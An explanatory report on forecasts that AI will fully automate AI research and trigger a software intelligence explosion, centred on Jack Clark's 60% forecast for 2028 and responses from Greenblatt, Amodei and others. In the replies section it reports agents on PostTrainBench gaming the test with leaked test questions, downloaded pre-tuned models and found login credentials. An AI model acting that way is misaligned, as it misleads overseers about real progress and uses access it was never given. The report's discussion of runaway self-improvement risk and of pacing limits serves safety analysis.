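# How likely is a rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI research? Probabilities given by safety researchers, forecasters and AI company staff

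## What these probabilities are about

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. AI already does a good part of this work. At the leading AI companies, the companies' own models now write most of the code. Since 2025, several safety researchers, forecasters and employees of those companies have published probabilities that AI will take over all of AI R&D and that AI will then improve much faster than it does today.

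The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement that would follow. Today's forecasters assume much less than Good did, because they only need AI to match people at developing AI.

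### The work and the feedback loop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two kinds of employee. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and gather data. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work much more finely. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement). Such a list describes how people do AI research, and AI might not need to do every task on it. For instance, AI systems that shared results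 in some other way would not need summary memos.

Handing these tasks to AI could create a feedback loop. AI progress comes from more computing power, or "compute", and better software, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including training methods, data, model structure and the surrounding tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop would run through software. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI, and the better AI enlarges the workforce again. Some improvements add researchers, because if a model needs half the compute, twice as many copies can run on the same chips. Others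 make each copy a better researcher.

Hardware could drive a similar loop, but more slowly, because new chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, so most of the forecasts are about a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning fast and accelerating progress from better software, without more or better chips.

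The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, and that the company uses all its capacity for running models on research.

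It is unclear whether millions of extra researchers would help that much. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask the reader to imagine an AI company with the same compute as a real one but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument has some force but is not conclusive, because with the number of chips fixed, each added researcher leaves less compute per person for experiments. Adding many researchers could therefore help less than removing them would hurt.

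### Automation and acceleration are separate claims

A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the probability that AI will fully automate AI R&D by some date and the probability that progress then becomes much faster. People in the field call these questions "timelines" and "takeoff", and some models address only one of them. For example, a simple model from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, covers when automation arrives but not how long the later steps would take (METR, 2026).

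Toner and colleagues describe how automation could arrive without the acceleration. In what they call the "fizzle", AI does more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that push this way:

- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. (Economists capture this in a quantity called the returns to research effort, r.)
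- Experiments need compute and training needs data, and both may run short.
- A few tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else.
- Some steps simply take time. A large training run can last three months or more.

Acceleration without full automation is also possible. In the workshop report's "expanding pie" model, AI takes over more and more tasks while people keep finding new contributions that only they can make. Progress may be very rapid, but humans remain central to it. So someone can give a high probability to either acceleration or full automation without giving a high probability to the other.

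Forethought distinguishes two kinds of acceleration. The first is a jump in speed, which would come soon after automation because so many more researchers would be at work. The second is a continuing acceleration, in which each improvement arrives faster than the last. Only the second is a software intelligence explosion, so a company whose progress tripled in speed and then stayed at that speed would not have had one.

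### What counts as automation

These forecasts depend heavily on definitions. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimates in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Her own scheme is based on how much output would fall if all the people were removed from a line of work. In farming it would fall by 100%, because no tractor runs a farm by itself. She defines *adequacy* as the point when the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines can produce at least a little on their own. *Parity* comes when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. *Supremacy* comes when output would rise without the people, as it would in chess if the aim were to win as many games as possible per dollar. The losses from removing the people and from removing the machines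 need not add up to 100%, since each makes the other more productive.

*AI R&D parity* applies this test to the leading AI company. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, uses the term in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) to mean that the company would lose less by dismissing every human who works on AI R&D than by going back to the AI of 2020. *Full automation of AI R&D* is stricter and means that dismissing all those people would barely slow progress. Greenblatt sets the limit at a slowdown of about 5%. Cotra has used 25% for the same term and calls her threshold pretty arbitrary.

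Forethought instead defines its term by what the system can do. *ASARA*, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", means AI that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. The definition contains no percentage, but in practice it comes close to full automation.

*Automated Coder* is a narrower milestone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model treats writing code and choosing research as different skills. Under the group's current definition, an Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At that point, AI has reached parity with humans in coding alone. The other skill needed for AI research is mostly *research taste*, the judgment about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a later milestone,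 the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all the coding and has the research taste of the best human researcher.

These milestones can be far apart, as the example of a hypothetical company shows. Its pace of progress is measured at four points in time, and the pace with all its people and AI is set to 100 each time. The other figures are invented and show the pace that would remain if it lost people or AI.

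| Check | Without human software engineers | Without AI for coding | Without any human R&D staff | With 2020-era AI only | Milestone newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 60 | 30 | 55 | Automated Coder |
| Second | 90 | 50 | 60 | 45 | AI R&D parity |
| Third | 95 | 45 | 80 | 42 | Full automation, by Cotra's 25% line |
| Fourth | 99 | 43 | 96 | 40 | Full automation, by Greenblatt's 5% line |

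At the first check, losing its engineers would hurt the company less than losing its coding models. It would still need its scientists, because the AI writes good code but chooses experiments badly. By the second check, losing the AI would hurt more than losing the entire staff, although losing the staff would still slow the company by 40%. At the third check, the company meets only one of the two thresholds set by Cotra and Greenblatt.

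The column for 2020-era AI shows how fast the company would move without modern AI, which is needed to calculate acceleration. At the fourth check, that speed is 40, and the company's actual speed is 100, so full automation has made it 2.5 times as fast. If the 40 were a 5, the speed-up would be twentyfold, even though the company would be just as automated.

These milestones concern what would happen if a company dismissed its staff, so AI could reach them without anyone losing a job. No company is likely to dismiss its staff just to test this. Cotra argues that AI could reach adequacy unnoticed, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that could barely manage it. Parity could be similarly hard to notice, since outsiders would have to infer it from indirect evidence.

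### Units for the speed-up

AI progress has no natural unit. Many forecasters use *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a company has four times as many chips as before, and improved algorithms halve the compute it needs for a given result, its effective compute has grown eightfold. But comparing an old algorithm with a new one requires deciding when two models are equally capable, which takes a separate measure of capability. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem, and its website now defaults to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks.

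*Years of progress in one year*, an easier measure to grasp, counts how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, fit into one calendar year. The interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* used a version of it when they asked AI researchers how long progress that would normally take ten years would take with advanced AI. They also asked about three and thirty years' worth of progress.

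This unit is easy to misread. Progress compounds, so if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, three years of progress in one would mean thousandfold growth, not thirtyfold. The unit's meaning also depends on whether the forecaster is counting all AI progress or only software progress. If better software and additional compute had each supplied half of recent progress, then with compute held fixed, software would have to improve at six times its recent rate to deliver three years of overall progress in one. A peak rate can also differ from the rate over a full year. A company moving at ten times the old pace makes what used to be a year's progress in about five weeks, but it might keep that up for only a few months.

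### Four ways of stating a forecast

The simplest forecasts give the probability of an event by a certain date, such as a 40% chance of full automation by the end of a given year. The number is a *credence*, meaning a person's degree of confidence. It rests on judgment because there is no record of past cases to count.

Others give a median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median leaves out the spread. Two people may give the same median date, ten years away, while one sees a serious chance of the event within three years and the other sees almost none.

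Statements about acceleration usually give the probability of a speed-up if research is automated, such as the chance that several years of progress would fit into one if AI did all the research. They don't estimate whether or when automation will happen. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of both events, so a 40% chance of automation by some date and a 50% chance of a large speed-up after it give a 20% chance that automation arrives by that date and the speed-up follows. This calculation works only if the 50% also holds when automation comes early, and it may not. Greenblatt thinks that the sooner automation arrives, the faster the later steps are likely to be.

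The last form is a distribution over the gap between two milestones, for example one probability that getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and another that it takes less than three. Greenblatt warns that subtracting one median date from another gives too long a gap, because each step has some chance of taking a very long time. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take one, two or six years, and the step from there to the second is independently also equally likely to take one, two or six. The median is two years for each step, but seven years for both together, so subtracting the first milestone's median date from the second's would give a gap of five years instead of two.

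A forecast in any of these forms may also assume something about politics. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's forecast allows for ordinary regulation but mostly not for an aggressive government effort to slow AI down. Someone who thinks such an effort is likely could accept either forecast and still expect automation to come later.

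## Jack Clark: 60% by the end of 2028

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a former technology reporter. He has written *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, for about ten years. In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He added that, if pushed for a 2027 figure, he would say 30%. He does not expect it in 2026, though he thinks a model well below the frontier could train its own successor within a year or two, as a proof of concept.

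These numbers put his median in 2028, at about the end of August if 30% of the probability falls before that year and another 30% is spread evenly across it. Clark writes that a miss by the end of 2028 would reveal some "fundamental deficiency" in current methods, which people would have to invent their way around. This implies a delay of more than a few months, but he does not say how long, so the remaining 40% is hard to place.

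### What the 60% refers to

Clark has described the event in several ways. At the start of the newsletter he describes an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end he describes a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that can train a successor by itself. According to MindStudio's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark*, he gave the 60% probability in his post on X to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that builds better AI in turn. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* the same week, he said it was more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so without help.

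Two weeks later, in an Oxford lecture that he printed in *Import AI 458*, he said that AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner. In a list of dated predictions in the same lecture, he put AI systems designing their successors in December 2028, more than two and a half years after the lecture. The two statements are compatible, since he said only that such AI "could" arrive within two years, but each on its own suggests a different forecast.

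The forecast's wording could decide whether it comes true. A company might own a system that could build its successor but never let it try, because an unsupervised training run would be expensive and risky. That would satisfy the newsletter's wording but not the post's. A commenter on *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, the blogger hashcollision's reply to Clark, asked how anyone would find out, given that Anthropic is obviously not going to run the test. It also matters whether the forecast requires a model to *train* its successor or to *design* it. A model could train one by rerunning its maker's existing recipe with more compute, which is mostly engineering, but to design one it would have to decide what to change.

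None of these wordings defines success relative to human performance. An AI that slowly and expensively built a slightly better successor might count, even if a team of humans and AI could have done it much faster. On Cotra's scale, that could be only adequacy. Clark's event could therefore come well before full automation, so his 60% is not directly comparable with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of under 30% for full automation by the same date. Different definitions may explain some of the gap.

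### The benchmark evidence

Clark says his reasoning comes mainly from public information, such as research papers and the products AI companies release. Outsiders can therefore check most of it without access to Anthropic's internal information. He grants that every benchmark, or standard test, is flawed, and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
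|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems that users reported in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| METR time horizon | Complete tasks at 50% reliability; the score is the time a skilled person needs | About 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Run the code behind a research paper and reproduce its results | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
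| MLE-Bench | Build machine learning systems for 75 Kaggle competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Fine-tune small models to do better on a given test | No earlier figure | 25–28%, against 51% for human work (April 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-optimisation task | Make a program that trains a small model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

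Clark begins with coding because AI systems are software, so an AI that writes software well can speed up work on them. SWE-Bench measures coding skill, and METR's time horizon measures how long AI can work without help. Between the two dates in the table, the horizon reached four minutes with GPT-4, 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 and about six hours with GPT-5.2. AI researchers spend much of their day on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and Clark points out that these now fall within the horizon.

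He then cites benchmarks for skills specific to research. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce other people's results, and MLE-Bench tests whether it can combine techniques to solve a practical problem. He also cites progress on kernels, the low-level code that lets chips run AI efficiently, but gives no trend for it. He says kernels suit AI unusually well because a computer can check automatically whether a new one works.

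PostTrainBench comes closest to the event he is forecasting, since the AI has to improve another AI. An agent receives one of four small open models and tries to raise its score on one of seven tests. The result is compared with the version that the model's own developers tuned and released, which is a strong human baseline. Clark says the agents achieve about half the uplift that people do, but it is their scores that are about half those of the human-tuned versions. If the models scored above zero before tuning, the agents achieved less than half of the human improvement.

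On Anthropic's own task, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times to 16.5 in November 2025, 30 in February 2026 and 52 in April. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four. The model's progress within a single year is significant, but these figures don't show that it is 13 times as good as a researcher, because the human figure covers a day's work at most and a person with a week might get much further.

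The last piece is an experiment in automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, reports the results. The gap to close was between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Clark later added in *Import AI 467* that the agents needed a human to point some of them in good research directions, and otherwise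 explored too few creative ideas.

In nearly all of this evidence, people give the AI a goal and a way to measure success. A team building a frontier model has to choose its own goals and interpret results that a program can't score. Clark takes this limit into account. He thinks AI can already automate vast parts of AI *engineering*, perhaps all of it, but that it is not yet clear how much of AI *research* it can automate. The benchmarks are good evidence for the engineering claim, so the 60% depends on how much the remaining research work matters.

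### Does AI research need new ideas?

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than like discovering general relativity. In his account, researchers take a system that works well, scale up its data or compute, fix what breaks and scale up again. They also run many variations on earlier experiments, and AI can choose the variations. Occasionally somebody has an idea that changes the field. His examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network at a time. Clark does not think AI can produce such radical ideas yet, but he thinks it may be able to automate its own development without them.

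This premise is more plausible for one successor than for a long series. Favaro and Clark write that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart. If so, a company can probably build its next model, and perhaps the one after that, from ideas it already has, and an unoriginal AI could do the same. Sustaining an acceleration would be harder. If AI made the routine work ten times faster, the company would run out of ideas sooner and then spend more of its time waiting for the next one. Clark accepts part of this, since he expects uncreative systems to improve themselves more slowly than creative ones.

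The contrast between Lego and relativity also leaves out much of the ordinary judgment in research, such as deciding which experiment should get a month on thousands of chips, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. These decisions require research taste but no new paradigm. Clark mentions them only briefly, when he allows that intuition helps researchers pick which settings to vary.

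Clark says more about the evidence against AI creativity. Mathematicians tried a Gemini model on around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought was of mildly broader interest. He also says mathematics and computer science might be unusually easy for AI, which would make them a poor guide to other fields. Finally, people still cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players in 2016. Clark takes the lack of a more impressive example in the ten years since as a weak sign against his view.

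The mathematical part of this is already out of date. In August 2026 Clark reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By the autumn, he had also reported in *Import AI 480* that a startup's system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. AI can clearly do more than routine work, but people had posed all of these questions beforehand, and others can check a proof. A lab choosing its next research direction has no ready-made question, and it may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

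Judging by his probabilities, Clark seems unsure of the premise. He says he gives only 30% for 2027 because AI research does need some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. His main argument plays down that need. His 60% for the end of 2028 leaves a 40% chance of a miss, which looks like roughly the chance he gives to the premise being wrong.

### No figure for the speed-up

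Clark doesn't estimate how much faster AI would improve once it could build its own successor. He told Axios that progress would, if anything, speed up. He described an intelligence explosion as AI systems suddenly starting to improve at blinding speed, but didn't say how likely that was. A month later, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he again predicted faster progress in the coming years without giving a rate.

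Favaro and Clark argue in *When AI builds itself* that the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste. In that case, people would spend most of their time setting directions, which makes up less than a tenth of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

But a fixed human share also limits the gain. If setting directions is 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% instantly, the whole job goes 20 times as fast, and further improvements to the AI's part add nothing. For the acceleration to keep compounding, the human share would have to keep shrinking or people would have to do their part faster. The calculation also leaves out the time that experiments need on a limited number of chips, which Favaro and Clark regard as a main determinant of large-scale research progress.

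### Replies to the forecast

The blogger hashcollision puts the chance of self-improvement without humans at under 10% by 2028, but considers it possible by 2036. hashcollision mainly objects that Clark shows AI automating many parts of AI research and then assumes it can run the whole process. Building a frontier model requires choosing the data, dividing up scarce compute, debugging training across thousands of machines, building reliable tests and deciding whether the result is safe to release. An AI that does several of these jobs well may not be able to manage them all together.

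Unreliability makes the problem worse. METR's headline time horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. An agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row without checking its work would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. In practice, agents can check their work and retry. This is practical when a test takes minutes, but much less so when the mistake is in the data for a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The post also notes that agents on PostTrainBench sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that others had already tuned, or using login credentials they had found. An AI that raised its successor's scores in this way would appear to be improving without learning anything useful.

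Two of hashcollision's other arguments are weaker. The first is that no model fully completed any of the programs it had to build from scratch in ProgramBench. Within a few months, as Clark reported, models had at least once perfectly rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs in MirrorCode, another demanding test of whole-program coding. The second is that AI cannot improve itself as fast as it can think, because chips, memory, power and data centres all take time to supply. This is a serious objection to a very fast takeoff, but Clark's forecast requires only one successor, which a company could train on chips it already has.

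Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher whose response appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, disputes Clark's premise about routine work. He expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but not to acquire research taste, creativity or the ability to build a coherent long-term agenda. If he is right, models could do most of the hours of work that people put into AI research, as Clark expects, but that work would still depend on abilities the models lack. Clark would probably find this objection the hardest to answer with benchmarks, because hardly any of the tests he cites require the AI to choose a problem. The objection would be much weaker if research taste improved with scale and training, as coding did.

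Some readers suspect a commercial motive. One commenter on hashcollision's post argues that Anthropic needs investors to believe in imminent self-improvement before it sells shares to the public. Both Anthropic and Clark do have a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of Clark, cites a Forbes estimate that he is worth $15.5 billion. These interests are a reason to rely more on the evidence than on his standing as an insider. They do not change the test scores, and organisations other than Anthropic built most of the tests.

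Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, answered Clark, "Then you'll die with the rest of us," according to MindStudio. He then drew a comparison to RBMK reactors, the Soviet design that failed at Chernobyl. Under certain conditions, the chain reaction in those reactors sped up when it should have died down, and Yudkowsky expects attempts to control superintelligence to run into similar hidden traps. His reply is about what would follow if Clark were right, so it isn't evidence that 60% is too high or too low.

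Clark shares at least some of the worry. He lists alignment first among the consequences of automated research, and calculates that if an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and its errors compound, accuracy drops to about 95% after 50 generations of AI and about 61% after 500.

### Clark's statements since May

Clark has continued to defend the forecast without changing the number. At a live event in New York in June, he named 2028 "if pressed", according to Wisdom of Crowds, the event's host. In their essay that month, he and Favaro address the objection about taste. They concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to choose good problems, but suggest that AI may acquire taste after lacking it for a while, as it did with explaining jokes. They cite an internal comparison in which Claude's suggestions for the next step in a research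 session improved from one model to the next, although they had deliberately picked moments where the human researcher had taken a detour.

Favaro and Clark also describe a future in which progress stalls, either because more data and compute don't produce judgment or because chips and energy run short. They think this is unlikely because every capability they can measure has kept following the same upward curve. That reason is weaker than it sounds, since judgment is the capability they have the fewest ways to measure.

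Clark came closest to backing away from his forecast in August. In *Import AI 467* he covered a study in which an agent handled the engineering for two unpublished research questions but wrote papers that the original researchers rejected. He called this a "somewhat bearish" signal for short timelines and wrote that a lack of creativity might delay fully automated AI development, but he gave no new probability. In the same issue he discussed OpenAI's ten mathematical results, which he thought could show either creative intuition or great skill at problems people had already defined.

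By October he sounded much bolder. 字母榜 reports that he told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok that the singularity had arrived. In *Import AI 480* he defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of the results, and he places the world in its early stages. His definition is broader than a common meaning of the word, runaway self-improvement, so his claim does not imply that his forecast came true two years early. For example, AI could prove theorems faster than mathematicians can read them while people still decided how to build the next model.

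## Forecasts and targets from other staff at AI companies

Clark's forecast included a probability and a date. Other current and former AI company staff have more often stated an expectation without a number, such as "a very strong chance", or a goal their company is working towards. These statements are hard to compare with Clark's 60% because readers have to guess what probability, if any, the speaker had in mind.

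### Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy recommendations for a national AI plan. In a blog post about them, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt examined this prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He knew of no other AI company with an official date, and noted that Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view.

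The term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer the way a remote worker does and work on a task by itself for days or weeks. Its maker could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

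Greenblatt argues that this definition implies automated AI research, though it doesn't mention it. He says AI that met the definition could advance AI by itself at least about as fast as human researchers do. It could also do nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027. On his reading, powerful AI is a higher bar than full automation of AI R&D, so anyone who gives powerful AI a 50% chance by some date must give full automation at least 50% by the same date.

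Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic gave powerful AI about a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027, so that he had something definite to criticise, but it is unclear whether Anthropic did. In its blog post, Anthropic wrote "We expect", which suggests more than 50%. It attributed the expectation to Amodei's essay, but Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which might mean 25%. It also wrote that powerful AI will be built during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt reads that as perhaps 80% by January 2029, and so probably a fairly high chance by the middle of 2027, though he thinks it could be consistent with only about 25% by early 2027.

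Clark's later numbers fit the weaker wording better. In May 2026 he gave a 30% chance of AI research being done without humans by the end of 2027, so he can't have given powerful AI, as Greenblatt understands it, more than a 30% chance by early 2027. Either Clark had become more cautious since September 2025, or he never meant "more likely than not" by "expect", or he reads the definition differently from Greenblatt.

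### Why Greenblatt gave the prediction 6%

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. To show how much would have to happen first, he worked backwards from an arrival in March 2027, adapting the timeline in AI 2027, a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project. He compressed that timeline to about 60% of its length because real progress had fallen a few months behind the scenario and Anthropic's date was half a year earlier than the scenario's.

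| Date | What AI would have to do inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Make research engineers 1.8 times as fast, and complete most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Make them almost 3 times as fast, and complete most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Make them about 5 times as fast, and complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do all or nearly all research engineering |
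| February 2027 | Do all or nearly all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | Meet Amodei's description of powerful AI |

His main objection was that existing trends pointed to much slower progress. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its usual rate, by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about 16 hours with 50% reliability and tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. Greenblatt halved METR's figures because he expected AI to do worse on real engineering work inside a company than on METR's tests. He concluded that December 2026 would look roughly like the row for March 2026.

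He considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development before fully automating engineering, but he estimated that even a tenfold speed-up of engineers might make overall AI progress only about 70% faster. A breakthrough could also push progress above the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happen about once a decade. Growth in the time horizon could accelerate, but it would have had to do so almost immediately.

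Greenblatt had more sympathy for the argument that AI had gone from barely able to do software engineering on its own to decent at it in the eighteen months to late 2025, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate the job. He accepted that this was a reason to trust the trend less. But he thought that even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not, because reaching it might take another one to four years.

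Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected but much slower than his aggressive timeline required. By May, when Clark published his forecast, METR's horizon had reached about 12 hours, months ahead of the extrapolation. The aggressive timeline also put massive but easily checked software projects in October or November, and Greenblatt reported during 2026 that AI could often do them. But the milestones in the later rows of the table look out of reach. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reported that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is far from completing most tasks that take many months. Anthropic's systems may have been better, but probably not by that much.

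The prediction has also become less likely as time has passed. Greenblatt reasoned that anyone who gave a 50% chance of powerful AI by March 2027 must have given something like a 25% chance of it arriving before October 2026. It did not arrive by then. With no other new information, that forecaster would now give about a 33% chance of it arriving by March 2027 (25 percentage points out of the remaining 75).

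### Amodei's own forecasts

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to possible disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He was more confident about coding, because a computer can check much of it, and expected AI to do it from end to end in one or two years.

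Deciding what to research is also hard to verify, so Amodei's doubt is close to the objection that Herbie Bradley raised against Clark. Amodei was still "almost sure", because he already saw models carry skills over from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. Patel replied that someone who really believed this wouldn't need to treat the two kinds of task differently. We can infer little about the next two years from a 90% probability over a decade, because someone who thought 2031 was the most likely year could give the same answer.

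For shorter periods, Amodei has mostly described the odds in words rather than numbers. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. A reader could reasonably take "decent" to mean anything from 20% to 60%.

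His main reason was that AI has long gotten predictably better at nearly every measurable skill as developers add compute and training tasks. If the trend continues, which he says is not certain, he thinks AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. But predicting a date from a smooth trend also requires a judgment about how good AI has to be. Greenblatt also extrapolated a smooth trend, and arrived at a later date because he thought the job required more capable AI.

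People can check at least one of Amodei's short-range forecasts. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That November, Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened, though he called the situation complicated. Amodei told Patel that it had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, which suggests that by this measure the forecast came true late, if at all. Amodei may have been counting code that never went through approval. He and Greenblatt both think the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to productivity, and Amodei called it "a very weak criterion".

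In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. His claim doesn't imply full automation, since people could still be doing essential parts of the work.

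In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also proposed legislation that would include speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". If governments adopted such limits, forecasts of what AI could do would become a poorer guide to what companies have it do.

So far the limits are too weak to make much difference. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog. He supposed for the sake of argument that Claude would need six more generations to get from the start of self-improvement to extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, which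 would barely change a forecast for the end of 2028.

Anthropic's official wording has become vaguer since 2025. In June 2026 it wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, and gave no date. A month earlier, it had published a research agenda that used the term "intelligence explosion" and included the question of how to run a fire drill for one. Axios commented that companies don't draw up fire drills for problems they think are decades away, which is probably true. But the agenda is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks an explosion is, because people also hold fire drills in buildings that are unlikely to burn.

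### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI has published target dates for automating its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the later date as March 2028.

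A reporter for The Information called this a "very specific prediction", but Pachocki, as quoted by Redwood Research, spoke of "internal goals and goal timelines" and added that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt couldn't tell how much the dates were a forecast and how much they were an ambition.

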